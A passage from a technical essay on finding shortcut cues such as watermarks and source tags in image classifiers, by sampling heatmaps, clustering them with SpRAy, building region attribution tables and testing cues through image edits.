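| LIME with inpainting in 2026 | about 12 seconds | about 170 hours |
| Grad-CAM in 2026 | 0.014 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Trained explainer in 2026 | 0.016 seconds | 13 minutes, plus training |
| A person reading the maps | 10 seconds (assumed) | 139 hours |

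Ribeiro and colleagues reported the 2016 figure, and the two newer LIME figures come from *Inpainting Insights*. Schinagl and colleagues reported the figures for Grad-CAM and for their trained explainer, a network that learns to draw heatmaps.

Ten seconds per map is probably optimistic. The crowd workers who improved the newsgroup classifier took 3.6 minutes to go through ten explanations and mark the bad words, or about 22 seconds each. At that pace, 50,000 explanations would take 300 hours.

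In 2016, computing time was the bottleneck for images, though not for every model. Explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, even with 5,000 samples. Explanations for tabular data are even faster today. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) measured 0.113 seconds per case for LIME with 500 samples on the COMPAS data about reoffending.

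LIME becomes slow again when the ranking has to be reliable. In the earlier example, separating two superpixels of similar weight took 12,800 samples. At the current speed, that many take nearly a minute per image, or about 33 days for the whole set. *Green LIME* (2025) argues that the extra running time and energy matter for such a widely used method, and applies the statistical theory of experimental design to the problem.

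The trained explainer avoids this computation in a different way. Training it took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors, but it saves time overall compared with one slower method after roughly 14,000 images. Once trained, it draws the map for a given class without using the model it is supposed to explain, so its maps can miss changes in that model. Schinagl and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning a vision transformer on photographs in which every picture of sunglasses also contained a small white circle. An explainer trained on the original model marked ordinary features of the class and missed the circle. The map moved to the circle only after they refined the explainer against the new model. For the same reason, scrambling the model's weights would not change the unrefined map. Anyone who uses such an explainer has to retrain or refine it whenever the model changes.

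None of these improvements reduces the time needed to read the explanations. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that sorts cancer pathology reports, of which the team had 1.04 million. They had earlier used LIME on a few hundred reports and found it very slow. A gradient method took one to two seconds per report, so they could explain about 13,000 in a few hours. Reading a selected sample helped them judge the model's reasoning, but they called the same approach "prohibitively difficult" for thousands of reports. Reading all 1.04 million at ten seconds each would take about 2,900 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

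### How many maps to read

Suppose a shortcut affects a share p of the images, and someone reads n maps chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them shows the shortcut is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses an illustrative value of p = 1%. The last column assumes the reader recognises the shortcut in only half of the maps that show it, which has the same effect as halving p.

| Maps read | Reader always recognises it | Reader recognises it half the time |
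|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 299 | 95% | 78% |
| 598 | 99.8% | 95% |

A rate of 1% is plausible. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that recognised horses by a source tag, a line of text in the corner of the photograph. The tag was on about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 classes. If the classes were equal in size, that would be 1% of all the images.

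By the same formula, if a reader finds no sign of the shortcut in 100 maps, it could still affect about 3% of the images, because a sample of 100 would miss a shortcut that common 5% of the time. In a set of 50,000, that is nearly 1,500 images. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of maps read, divided again by the share of affected cases the reader would recognise. If the reader would recognise half of them, 100 clean maps only rule out rates above about 6%.

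Assuming that a reader recognises only half the cases may not be too pessimistic, because people tend to miss rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching for a target missed 7% of targets when these appeared in 50% of trials, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. If 1% of maps show a shortcut, a reader who misses 30% of those maps needs to view 427 maps for a 95% chance of noticing it, compared with 299 for a reader who misses none.

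*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not consistently change. Radiologists and airport security officers did not reliably differ from novices. The effect was stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Someone reading heatmaps gets no such feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them. However, the people in these experiments knew what they were looking for, and someone checking a model for unknown shortcuts usually doesn't.

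The explanation method can also miss the shortcut. On the scanned pages where LIME with text boxes ranked the identification code first, LIME with SLIC superpixels ranked it in the top five only a third of the time. If a method marks a shortcut in a third of the affected images and the reader recognises half of those, the reader needs to view about 1,800 maps to have a 95% chance of finding a shortcut present in 1% of images. At ten seconds per map, that takes five hours.

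### Most odd-looking maps are false alarms

A heatmap can look strange for harmless reasons, such as a grid that is too coarse, a noisy explanation or an object in an unusual place. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 5% of the maps without a shortcut look odd enough to flag. In the earlier example, about six of the 598 maps show the shortcut, and the reader recognises three of them. The reader also flags about 30 harmless maps, so only one in 11 flagged maps shows the shortcut. Even if the reader recognised all six, five out of six flagged maps would be harmless.

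Reviewers can reduce false alarms by waiting until the same cue has turned up several times, because harmless oddities are likely to be of many different kinds, but this means reading more maps. To have a 95% chance of recognising a shortcut at least three times when it appears in 1% of maps, a reader who recognises every instance needs about 630 maps, and one who recognises half of them needs about 1,260. Even a repeated cue doesn't prove that the model relies on it. In the dog-breed experiment, heatmaps also marked the planted text tag for a model that ignored it.

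It is therefore better to test a suspicious cue directly. After heatmaps highlighted the source tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues cut it out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the classifier's evidence for "horse". They then pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained on the same dataset hardly reacted when they removed the tag, so the tag was a serious problem only for the first model. Each test takes only a few runs of the model, and most of the time goes into editing the pictures by hand.

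Reviewers can also measure how reliable their own reading is by training a second model with a planted shortcut, such as a watermark, mixing some of its maps into the sample and counting how many they catch. This might also make them more alert. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short blocks with frequent targets and feedback made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards. But if reviewers become more willing to flag maps without getting better at telling which ones show a shortcut, they will flag more harmless maps too. And a reviewer who catches a planted watermark may still miss a subtler cue.

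### Why the maps do not add up

A reviewer can combine explanations of text by adding feature weights. The word "squamous" is the same feature in every pathology report, so Dhaubhadel and colleagues could add up its weights within each report and then compare reports. Tables also allow this, because a column is the same feature in every row.

LIME divides each photograph into superpixels separately, so superpixel 12 may be a dog's ear in one picture and a piece of sky in the next. Averaging the weights of superpixel 12 over a dataset would therefore be meaningless.

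Averaging 50,000 Grad-CAM heatmaps cell by cell is easy because the cells have fixed positions, but the average mostly shows where photographers put their subjects. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of ships, where the important feature may be the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow, depending on the picture. The average over all the ships highlights the centre of the image.

Averaging the heatmaps can reveal a cue that always appears in the same place, but a cue that moves around is much harder to see. Suppose a fifth of the pictures in a class have a watermark that is equally likely to be in any of the four corners. The watermark then produces heat in each corner in only 5% of the maps, so that heat is a twentieth of its usual strength in the average.

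To recognise the watermark as one cue, someone has to name it. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that a map shows which pixels were influential but not what they represent. In a manual review, reviewers supply the names, which may be inconsistent. If one reviewer writes "corner", another "text" and a third "background", nobody will notice that all three saw the same watermark. A team that shares the work should agree on a list of terms after a short trial and keep the images, so that they can relabel earlier maps when a new kind of cue appears. Software can do some of this work by grouping similar heatmaps or naming image regions.

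A harder problem is that a heatmap can't mark something that isn't in the picture, such as a hospital tag missing from an X-ray. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) fine-tuned a network to tell sheep from cows, and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep but not in the test pictures. The network learned to rely on the square, and often labelled test sheep as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep.

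Reading more maps would not have helped, because no map can show the cue if none of the test images contains it.

Bacha and George found the square by tracing the mistake back to the training data. For each training picture, they computed the change in the network's weights that would reduce the error on that picture, and compared it with the change that would reduce the error on the test picture. The most influential training pictures showed sheep with the red square. They then mapped which pixels of those pictures the influence depended on, and the map marked the square.

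This is good evidence that a review limited to test images can miss a shortcut, but it doesn't show that ordinary heatmaps would have failed on the training images. The square was visible there, so Grad-CAM might have marked it too. Including some training images in every review is a simple precaution. For a model already in use, the sample should also include recent images from where it is used, because they may contain cues that are in neither the training set nor the test set.

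### Submodular pick

In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a method called submodular pick to reduce the time spent reading explanations. It chooses a small set of explanations that together show as many important features as possible.

The user first sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. LIME then explains every case in the dataset and puts the results in a table W, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The entry W_ij is the size of feature j's weight in explanation i, ignoring its sign. Each feature gets an overall importance

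I_j = √( Σ_i W_ij )

so a feature counts for more if it has large weights or appears in many explanations. The coverage of a chosen set V is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of its explanations:

c(V) = Σ_j I_j, over the features j with W_ij > 0 for some i in V

Finding the set of B explanations with the highest coverage is too slow for large datasets, so the method picks one explanation at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most coverage. Coverage is "submodular", meaning that an explanation adds the same amount or less as the chosen set grows, because some of its features may already be covered. This property guarantees that the step-by-step choice reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

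In a small example, four explanations contain the features {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {4}, and every weight is 1. Features 1, 2 and 3 each appear twice, so each has an importance of √2, or about 1.41. Feature 4 appears once and has an importance of 1. The table shows how much coverage each explanation would add at each step, with ties going to the one listed first.

| Explanation | First pick | Second pick | Third pick |
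|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 2.83 (chosen) | – | – |
| {2, 3} | 2.83 | 1.41 (chosen) | – |
| {1, 3} | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0 |
| {4} | 1 | 1 | 1 (chosen) |

With a budget of two, the reader never sees feature 4. The step-by-step search worked correctly, since {1, 2} and {2, 3} have the highest coverage of any pair. Two explanations chosen at random would include {4} half the time, so if feature 4 is a rare shortcut, a random sample is more likely to reveal it than submodular pick. With a budget of three, submodular pick always includes {4}, while a random choice includes it three times in four.

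The square root helps rare features somewhat. In a set of 50,000 explanations where each feature present has a weight of 1, a feature that appears in 20% of them has an importance of 100, and one that appears in 1% has an importance of about 22. The first is 20 times as common but only about 4.5 times as important. Common features also stop adding coverage once the reader has seen them. Even so, a text dataset may have thousands of distinct words, and ten explanations with ten words each can cover at most 100 of them.

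In the 800 simulated runs by Ribeiro and colleagues, where the task was to choose the better of two random forests, LIME with submodular pick beat every other combination. Its lead over LIME with random picks was largest when the simulated user saw only a few explanations. Submodular pick also greatly improved the crowd workers' ability to choose between the two newsgroup classifiers. When cleaning up the worse classifier, workers who saw submodular picks removed an average of 200 words, compared with 157 for those who saw random picks, and their resulting classifiers were more accurate.

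But all these tests involved common shortcuts. The artificial features in the simulations and the word "Posting" in the newsgroups each appeared in more than a tenth of the training examples. The results are strong evidence that submodular pick saves time on problems like these, but they don't show whether it would find a shortcut that affects 1% of cases.

The method reduces the number of explanations a person has to read, but LIME still has to explain every case before the first pick. At the current speed, this would take 62 hours for 50,000 images. A random subset of 2,000 would take about two and a half hours, and a shortcut present in 1% of the images would still appear in about 20 of them.

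For images, it is also unclear what the columns of the table should be. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that the importance score would have to use a feature that can be compared between superpixels in different pictures, such as colour, and left this to future work. Colour would probably group patches of snow together, but it would also group them with white walls and clouds.

### Random, stratified and error-focused samples

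Of the three, only a random sample directly estimates how often something happens. If 6 of 600 random maps show a watermark, about 1% of all the maps probably do. But a random sample includes few cases from small groups. Of the 264,947 breast cancer reports that Dhaubhadel and colleagues had, 73% were ductal carcinoma and only 3.5% were a mixed ductal and lobular type, so a random sample of 300 would contain about ten of the mixed type.

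A stratified sample takes a set number of maps from each group. If a shortcut affects a fifth of the pictures in one class, as the source tag did with horses, 14 maps from that class give a 95% chance of seeing it. With 20 classes of equal size, 14 maps from each make 280, only slightly fewer than the 299 needed for the same chance when sampling at random from the whole dataset. Stratifying helps much more when the affected class is small. If the class makes up only 0.5% of the dataset, the same shortcut affects 0.1% of all images, and a random sample needs nearly 3,000 maps, while 14 from the class are still enough. Seeing 14 pictures of horses together may also make it easier to notice that the maps highlight the same corner in several of them.

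Dhaubhadel and colleagues sampled at most 1,000 reports for each combination of true label and predicted label. This gives rare cancers and rare kinds of mistake a larger share of the sample than they have in the full dataset, so estimates for the whole dataset have to weight each group by its real size. For example, if a cue appears in 10% of the maps from a group that makes up 3.5% of the data, and in no other group, it affects 0.35% of the dataset.

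An error-focused sample, which contains only wrong predictions, can be very efficient. Suppose a model gets 2,500 of 50,000 images wrong, and a visible shortcut causes 250 of those mistakes. Someone who reviews only mistakes needs 29 maps for a 95% chance of seeing the shortcut. A random sample from all 50,000 images would need 598 maps if the shortcut never appeared in a correct prediction.

However, many shortcuts show up mainly in correct predictions. The classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies illustrates why.

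| Photograph | Prediction | Can a heatmap mark the snow? |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | right | yes |
| Husky on snow | wrong | yes |
| Wolf without snow | wrong | no |
| Husky without snow | right | no |

Only pictures of huskies on snow show both an error and visible evidence of its cause. If the dataset has no huskies on snow, all the visible evidence is in the correctly labelled wolves, which a sample focused on errors leaves out. The network mistook the sheep for cows because the cue was missing, as with the wolves without snow.

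Hinns and Martens measured how far a shortcut can develop before it affects accuracy. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the training zebras. When 15% of the zebras had one, the attributions already showed that the watermark had a strong influence. At 25%, it ranked about 2.3 on average among the 12 image regions they compared, but accuracy on test images with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points, so reviewing misclassified images would have been a poor way to find the shortcut.

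Reading misclassified reports is still useful for finding other problems, including wrong labels. Dhaubhadel and colleagues read all 29 reports in one group that the model had wrongly classified as squamous cell carcinoma. Some contained conflicting evidence, but others mentioned only squamous cell carcinoma, which suggests that their recorded labels didn't match the reports.

A reviewer with time for 600 maps could reasonably read 300 at random, 200 correct predictions spread evenly over the classes, and 100 mistakes. The random sample gives an estimate of how common each cue is, and the other two improve the chances of finding cues in small classes and unusual errors. The reviewer should fix these numbers before starting and record how many maps of each kind showed nothing, because the upper limit on how common an unseen shortcut could be depends on that count. Even a careful plan can fail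 if the cue is hard to recognise. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by hand, but noticed that their neural network was using the padding at the edges of pictures to recognise aeroplanes only after a computer had grouped the heatmaps.

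## Summarising thousands of explanations by computer

A computer can sort 50,000 heatmaps into a few groups of similar ones, or reduce them to a table with one row for each named part of the picture. Other programs skip the heatmaps and search the network's internal features for shortcuts. These summaries save most of the reading, and one of them exposed a shortcut that people had missed. But someone still has to work out what each group or row represents and whether the model should be using that information.

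### Grouping similar heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the aeroplane padding with a method they call spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It handles one class at a time, in four steps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture in the class. They used LRP.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size. They added up the relevance in each cell of a 20 by 20 grid, and got similar results with grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50.
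3. Link each map to the few maps that differ least from it.
4. Look for groups with many links inside them and few to the rest, and show those groups to a person.

To find the number of groups, SpRAy records the links in a matrix W, with a 1 for each linked pair of maps and a 0 otherwise. A second matrix, D, has each map's number of links on its diagonal. SpRAy then computes the eigenvalues of L = D − W and sorts them from the smallest. The number of zeros equals the number of groups that have no links between them. Real groups usually share a few links, which turns some of the zeros into small positive numbers. The number of eigenvalues before a sudden jump, called the eigengap, then indicates the number of groups.

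If the first three of five maps are all linked to one another and the last two are linked to each other, the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3. The two zeros mean there are two groups. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between the groups changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.08, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1, but the jump still comes after the second eigenvalue. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.

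They applied this to a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, both trained on the PASCAL VOC photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small local patterns and feeds the summary to a linear model. The two models ranked horse pictures above the rest about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier, so the scores gave no reason for suspicion.

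The heatmaps of the Fisher vector classifier split into four groups. One group highlighted a horse and its rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other features of riding competitions. The other two highlighted a source tag near the bottom of the picture, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape ones. The tagged photographs all came from the same online collection of horse pictures. The dataset had been a popular benchmark for years without anyone noticing the tags.

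The network's heatmaps formed a single group, and so did the raw photographs. The division in the older classifier's heatmaps therefore reflected what that classifier had learned, and sorting the photographs alone would not have revealed it. The edited pictures of horses and the Ferrari confirmed that this classifier relied on the tag.

The horse case is a good demonstration of SpRAy but not quite a discovery, because the researchers already knew about the tag from reading heatmaps by hand. A plain average of the horse heatmaps also showed heat at the bottom left, where the tag usually was. The aeroplane case is stronger evidence for SpRAy. The eigenvalues of the network's aeroplane heatmaps had unusually large gaps, and one group of heatmaps showed heat on the padding added to make pictures square, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. Changing the type of padding strongly affected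 the network's output.

SpRAy can also use Grad-CAM maps, which are already small grids. LIME gives one weight per superpixel, so each weight has to be copied to that superpixel's pixels before the map is shrunk.

### Why clustering splits a cue that moves

The source tag produced two groups instead of one, probably because its position or shape differs between portrait and landscape pictures once the software resizes them to the same square.

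Suppose each map has a single hot cell with a value of 1. Two maps with a tag in different corners differ in two cells, so the distance between them is √2. The distance is the same between a map with a tag in the corner and a map with its hot cell on the horse. The program therefore has no basis in the maps for grouping the two tags together. If 100 pictures in a class of 500 have a tag, spread evenly over the four corners, the best result to hope for is four groups of 25.

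Coarser grids help when a cue such as a tag shifts by a few pixels, because it stays in the same cell, but not when it moves across the picture.

### Larger datasets and harder cues

A person can look at every set of eigenvalues when there are 20 classes, but this is impractical for ImageNet's 1,000. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore scored each class by how cleanly its heatmaps separate into groups, and used the scores to decide which classes to look at first. The score compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them, averaged over several ways of grouping. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

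The class "laptop" had a very high score because it contained many nearly identical product pictures. Other classes, including "garbage truck" and "carton", contained watermarks. For "stole", a kind of shawl, one group of heatmaps highlighted the heads of mannequins.

To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues manually inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. A very high score was a strong sign of a possible shortcut. For other classes the score was close to useless, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes had a possible shortcut. The team decided what counted as a shortcut, so these results depend partly on their opinion of what a "stole" or a "laptop" should look like.

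A reviewer who checks only the most distinct group can miss a problem. For "swimming trunks", the program made 32 groups, and the two most distinct contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed bare male torsos, which often appear with swimming trunks but shouldn't count as evidence for them.

Anders and colleagues also tested the method on handwritten digits, adding a colour cue themselves so that they knew what it should find. They trained ten networks, each with a fifth of the examples of a different digit coloured. They then coloured every validation image, so that a network relying on colour would give the same answer for almost all of them. For five digits, the network often made this mistake and the score was high. For the digit 8, the network made the mistake fairly often but the score was near zero. For the digit 1, the score was high although the network made the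 mistake comparatively rarely. The method therefore produced at least one miss and one doubtful alarm among ten networks, on images far simpler than photographs.

The hardest test so far is Delzer and Bender (2026), *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which used SpRAy to label pictures by whether they had a known misleading cue. Each dataset had two classes, each split into pictures with and without the cue, making four groups. In most of the datasets, one or two of these groups contained only ten of the 1,000 pictures. For each group, the table shows what share of the pictures SpRAy put there were correctly labelled for the cue.

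| Pictures | Misleading cue | Labels correct in each of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares | brightness of the background | 100%, 100%, 82%, 99.8% |
| Smiling faces | opacity of a watermark | 99%, 20%, 58%, 99% |
| Breast cancer tissue | colour cast from the hospital | 71%, 65%, 99.8%, 82% |
| Ovarian follicles | size of the follicle | 87%, 76%, 63%, 97% |
| Blond hair | gender | no usable groups |

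The 20% is six out of 30: SpRAy put 30 pictures in a group that really had ten members, and only six of the 30 belonged there. The squares, faces and tissue each came in two versions with differently sized groups, and SpRAy gave no usable labels for one version of the faces.

Producing even these figures took a lot of human work. Four automatic clustering programs "almost never produced usable labels", so Delzer and Bender plotted the maps as points and drew the groups by hand. They tried many settings, and the layer from which they took the relevance scores mattered most. An early layer worked best for the squares and a late one for the other pictures. Clear heatmaps did not always produce clear groups. Delzer and Bender could tell a good plot from a bad one because they knew which cue to look for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

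Their test was much harder than the horse case. The source tag was on about 20% of the horse pictures, while the rare groups in their test made up 2% of a class. The watermark on the faces was in every picture and differed only in opacity, so its position could not be used to tell the pictures apart.

Some of the failures might have been useful findings. SpRAy grouped the tissue images by a black bar that covered part of a few of them, all in the same class, and it grouped the faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted the bar and the background colour as distractions because they were looking for other cues, but a hospital checking its model would want to know about the bar.

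### Averaging the heat within named regions

Hinns and Martens avoid the problem of position by naming the regions first. A segmentation model outlines parts such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark" in each picture, and their Segment Attribution Table records the average attribution in each part:

ā = (1/Z) Σ M(x, y) · A(x, y)

A is the heatmap, M is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and Z is the number of pixels in the region. The method drops the sign of the result, so strong evidence against a class also counts as influence. Averaging ā over many pictures gives one row per name. Watermarks in the top left and bottom right corners both go into the row "watermark", so a cue stays in a single row even when its position varies between pictures. The method accepts any kind of heatmap, including LIME's.

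Their example comes from the networks that they trained on horses and watermarked zebras:

| Region | Average attribution |
|---|---|
| Watermark | 0.0135 |
| Mane | 0.0051 |
| Hooves | 0.0013 |

The watermark's average attribution per pixel is more than twice the mane's and about ten times the hooves'. Averaging per pixel can make small regions look more important than they are in total. If the watermark covered 500 pixels and the mane 3,000, their total attributions would be about 6.8 and 15.3, which reverses the order. The tables also record the totals, and both measures are worth checking.

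When some pictures lack a region, relative aggregation averages only over the pictures where it appears, while absolute aggregation counts it as zero in the others. Absolute aggregation can therefore hide a rare cue. If only a fifth of the pictures had the watermark in the table, its relative average would still be 0.0135, but its absolute average would be 0.0027, below that of a mane that appears in every picture. The relative average, together with the number of pictures it is based on, is better for finding shortcuts.

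The watermark showed up in these tables well before it affected accuracy, but the tables are less good at showing how serious a shortcut is. As the share of marked zebras rose beyond 25%, the watermark's average rank moved only from 2.3 to 1.5, while the gap in accuracy between test pictures with and without watermarks grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. At that extreme, the network classified every picture with a watermark as a zebra.

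This experiment favoured the method in two ways. First, Hinns and Martens computed the tables on test pictures that all had a watermark, so the cue was rare only in training. Second, they already knew to look for the watermark. ChatGPT had suggested twelve typical regions for each animal, which they then edited, and for this test they replaced "neck" with "watermark". A list of a zebra's typical parts would not normally include a watermark, and without that row the tables would not have recorded the heat on it.

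A simple precaution is to add a row for everything outside the named regions. If a lot of heat falls there, a name is probably missing. General names such as "text", "border" and "background" also belong on every list.

The segmentation model can also distort the ranking. Hinns and Martens found that six attribution methods largely agreed on pictures of chihuahuas, but they warn that this agreement can be misleading. Their diagrams rank undetected regions last, so a part that the segmentation model detects in nearly every picture ranks higher whichever attribution method is used.

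The numbers are easiest to interpret when there are two models to compare. Another experiment compared a network trained on actions that nearly always took place in the same setting, such as climbing on rock walls, with one trained on more varied pictures. For the three actions plotted, the second network gave more weight to the person and generally less to rock or water. But the person was the most influential region in only one of the six plots, so the second network still relied heavily on the surroundings.

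### Looking for concepts inside the network

Some newer methods use the network's internal features, which may separate things that overlap in a heatmap, such as a dog's fur and its shape.

Concept relevance propagation runs LRP's backward pass through selected feature maps only. This produces a separate heatmap for each internal feature, such as one for the mouth and one for the watermark. Delzer and Bender used it to produce the heatmaps for SpRAy. A person still has to find out what each feature responds to, usually by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

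Concept activation vectors work the other way round, starting from a cue that someone has already named. They are the basis of TCAV, which the participants in the dog-breed study used. The user collects pictures with the cue and without it, and fits a linear boundary between the activations they produce at one layer. The vector v at right angles to this boundary points towards "more of the cue". The model's sensitivity for one picture is

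S = ∇f(a) · v

where a stands for the picture's activations and f for the class score that the rest of the network computes from them. If S is positive, slightly more of the cue would raise the score. Delzer and Bender advise taking both sets of pictures from the same class. If all the tagged pictures showed horses and all the others showed cars, v would partly point from "car" to "horse", and a model that ignored the tag could seem to depend on it. Anders and colleagues combine the two approaches by using a group found with SpRAy as the set of pictures with the cue.

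The activations can also be grouped directly. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, trained a small network on pictures of cats, which usually had a red patch, and dogs, which usually had a blue one. They clustered the activations at four layers and described each picture by the sequence of clusters its activations fell into. Of the 24 possible paths, three covered 9,997 of 10,000 pictures. One contained almost only blue patches, another almost only red ones, and the third a mixture of colours with about as many cats as dogs. When they randomised the colours of the patches, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%, which confirmed that the network had learned the patches and not the animals.

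However, the cue was very obvious, and the researchers had planted it in 90% of the pictures. Anders and colleagues tested a weaker cue, a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in a similar dataset. They looked for unusual activations but did barely better than guessing.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, search for shortcuts automatically. They train a second network to reproduce part of a vision transformer's computation using features, only a few of which are active at a time, so that each is more likely to stand for a single recognisable thing. The second network's weights show how strongly one feature feeds into another. A feature counts as a shortcut if it strongly influences the class but rarely appears with it. The search found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier researchers had reported.

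The weights seem to reflect what the models use. When Chen and colleagues switched off the ten most important features for each of 50 classes, the average accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, fell from 60% to 22%. Switching off random features changed it by only six points. In a dataset where water birds usually appear in front of water, they switched off the features that differed between land and water backgrounds. This raised accuracy on water birds over land from 48% to 71% and lowered accuracy on land birds over land by three points.

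But their definition misses an important kind of shortcut, one that appears in most pictures of a class. Chen and colleagues counted how often features occur together in three large picture collections. If nearly every wolf in those collections stood on snow, snow would have a strong influence and appear often, so the method would classify it as a genuine feature of wolves. The method can find a bird feeder because most hummingbird pictures don't have one. The search needs no labels for the features, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to interpret the features it finds.

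A simpler check is possible when each object already has a box drawn around it. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, delete one patch at a time from a transformer's input and record the drop in the probability of the correct class. They need no baseline because they delete the patch instead of painting over it. They then divide the average drop for patches outside the box by the average for those inside, and do the same with the largest drops. A ratio above 1 suggests the model relies on something other than the object.

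The two ratios can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 96 patches lie inside the box, each with a drop of 0.01, and 100 lie outside, all with a drop of zero except one, a watermark with a drop of 0.30. The ratio of averages is 0.3, which suggests no problem, but the ratio of the largest drops is 30. Neither ratio would reveal a watermark that covers two patches if either patch is enough for the prediction, because deleting one at a time then changes nothing. They also wouldn't reveal any cue inside the box. The check takes 197 model runs per picture, or nearly ten million for 50,000 pictures.

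Language models can do some of the naming. Kroeger and Bindschaedler prompt one to describe the concepts that separate similar paths through a vision transformer. Such a name is a guess until someone tests it. A feature called "graffiti" may instead respond to bright colours on metal, which could be tested with pictures of freshly painted freight cars without graffiti.

### What averaging removes and what it keeps

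As far as random errors are concerned, it is reasonable to trust a summary of thousands of maps more than any single map. If the errors in different maps are independent, averaging n maps divides the error by √n. In the earlier calculation, a LIME weight had a standard error of 0.013, and averaging over 1,000 pictures would reduce this to 0.0004.

Averaging doesn't reduce errors that go in the same direction in every map. Grad-CAM's score of 22.7% in the part of the picture that the blind-zone network couldn't use was already an average over 100 pictures, and averaging over 10,000 would only measure the same fault more precisely. If LIME hides black spiders by painting them black, the row for "spider" will stay close to zero however many black spiders there are. Clustering can make such errors more convincing, because a fault that recurs in the same place forms a neat group.

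Random noise can also remain after averaging if the software removes the signs first. Noise with a standard deviation of σ averages to zero when its positive and negative values can cancel. If the software takes absolute values first, the average settles at about 0.8σ, and if it sets negative values to zero, as Grad-CAM does, at about 0.4σ.

Segment Attribution Tables average the attributions within each region and then take the absolute value, so more of the noise cancels in large regions than in small ones. Suppose the heatmaps are pure noise, independent from pixel to pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over many pictures, a region of 25 pixels would get an average attribution of about 0.0016, and a region of 2,500 pixels about 0.00016. The small region would seem ten times as important, although neither matters.

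Two controls catch many of these problems. The first adds a row for a randomly placed patch of the same size as the suspicious region. The second recomputes the whole summary for the same network with scrambled weights. A group or row that still appears after the scrambling probably doesn't reflect anything the model learned. Neither control would catch every error, since some appear only in trained networks.

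### Summarise, sample, then change the cue

It makes sense to start with both clustering and tables because they have different weaknesses. Clustering needs no list of names, but it splits a cue into different clusters when the cue's position varies. A table keeps that cue together, but only if its name is on the list.

The next step is to read some maps from every group, including the large group of apparently ordinary pictures. As in the earlier calculation, reading 14 maps from a group gives a 95% chance of seeing a cue that affects a fifth of it. With 20 classes and four groups in each, that makes 1,120 maps. At ten seconds per map, reading them takes about three hours, compared with 139 hours for the full set. Groups of 30 pictures or fewer are worth reading in full.

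This reading produces suspicions, which can be settled by again removing the cue from some pictures, adding it to others and rerunning the model. Since any edit may affect the predictions, the test also needs a control, such as adding a meaningless strip of the same size in the same place. If adding a source tag changed 40 of 200 predictions and adding the strip changed six, the tag itself would account for changes in about 17% of predictions, give or take six percentage points.

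Each picture should be compared with its own edited copy. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead compared horse pictures with hurdles to horse pictures without them, and both models recognised horses more often when there were hurdles. Yet the neural network's heatmaps did not highlight the hurdles. Pictures with hurdles tend to show the horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network was probably responding to that. Erasing the hurdles from the same pictures would have tested their effect more directly.

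Some cues, such as a person's gender or the colour cast of a tissue sample, are hard to edit by hand. A counterfactual explainer can help by using an image generator to edit a picture just enough to change the model's prediction. Delzer and Bender show a face that the model relabelled as "smiling" after the generator made the watermark bolder without changing the mouth. They added such misleading pictures to the training data with their correct labels. On one version of the smiling dataset, this raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 51.3% to 79.6% without anyone labelling the cue. They used a second model, trained on balanced data, to decide which pictures still showed an unsmiling face, but a hospital would need a doctor to make the equivalent judgement.
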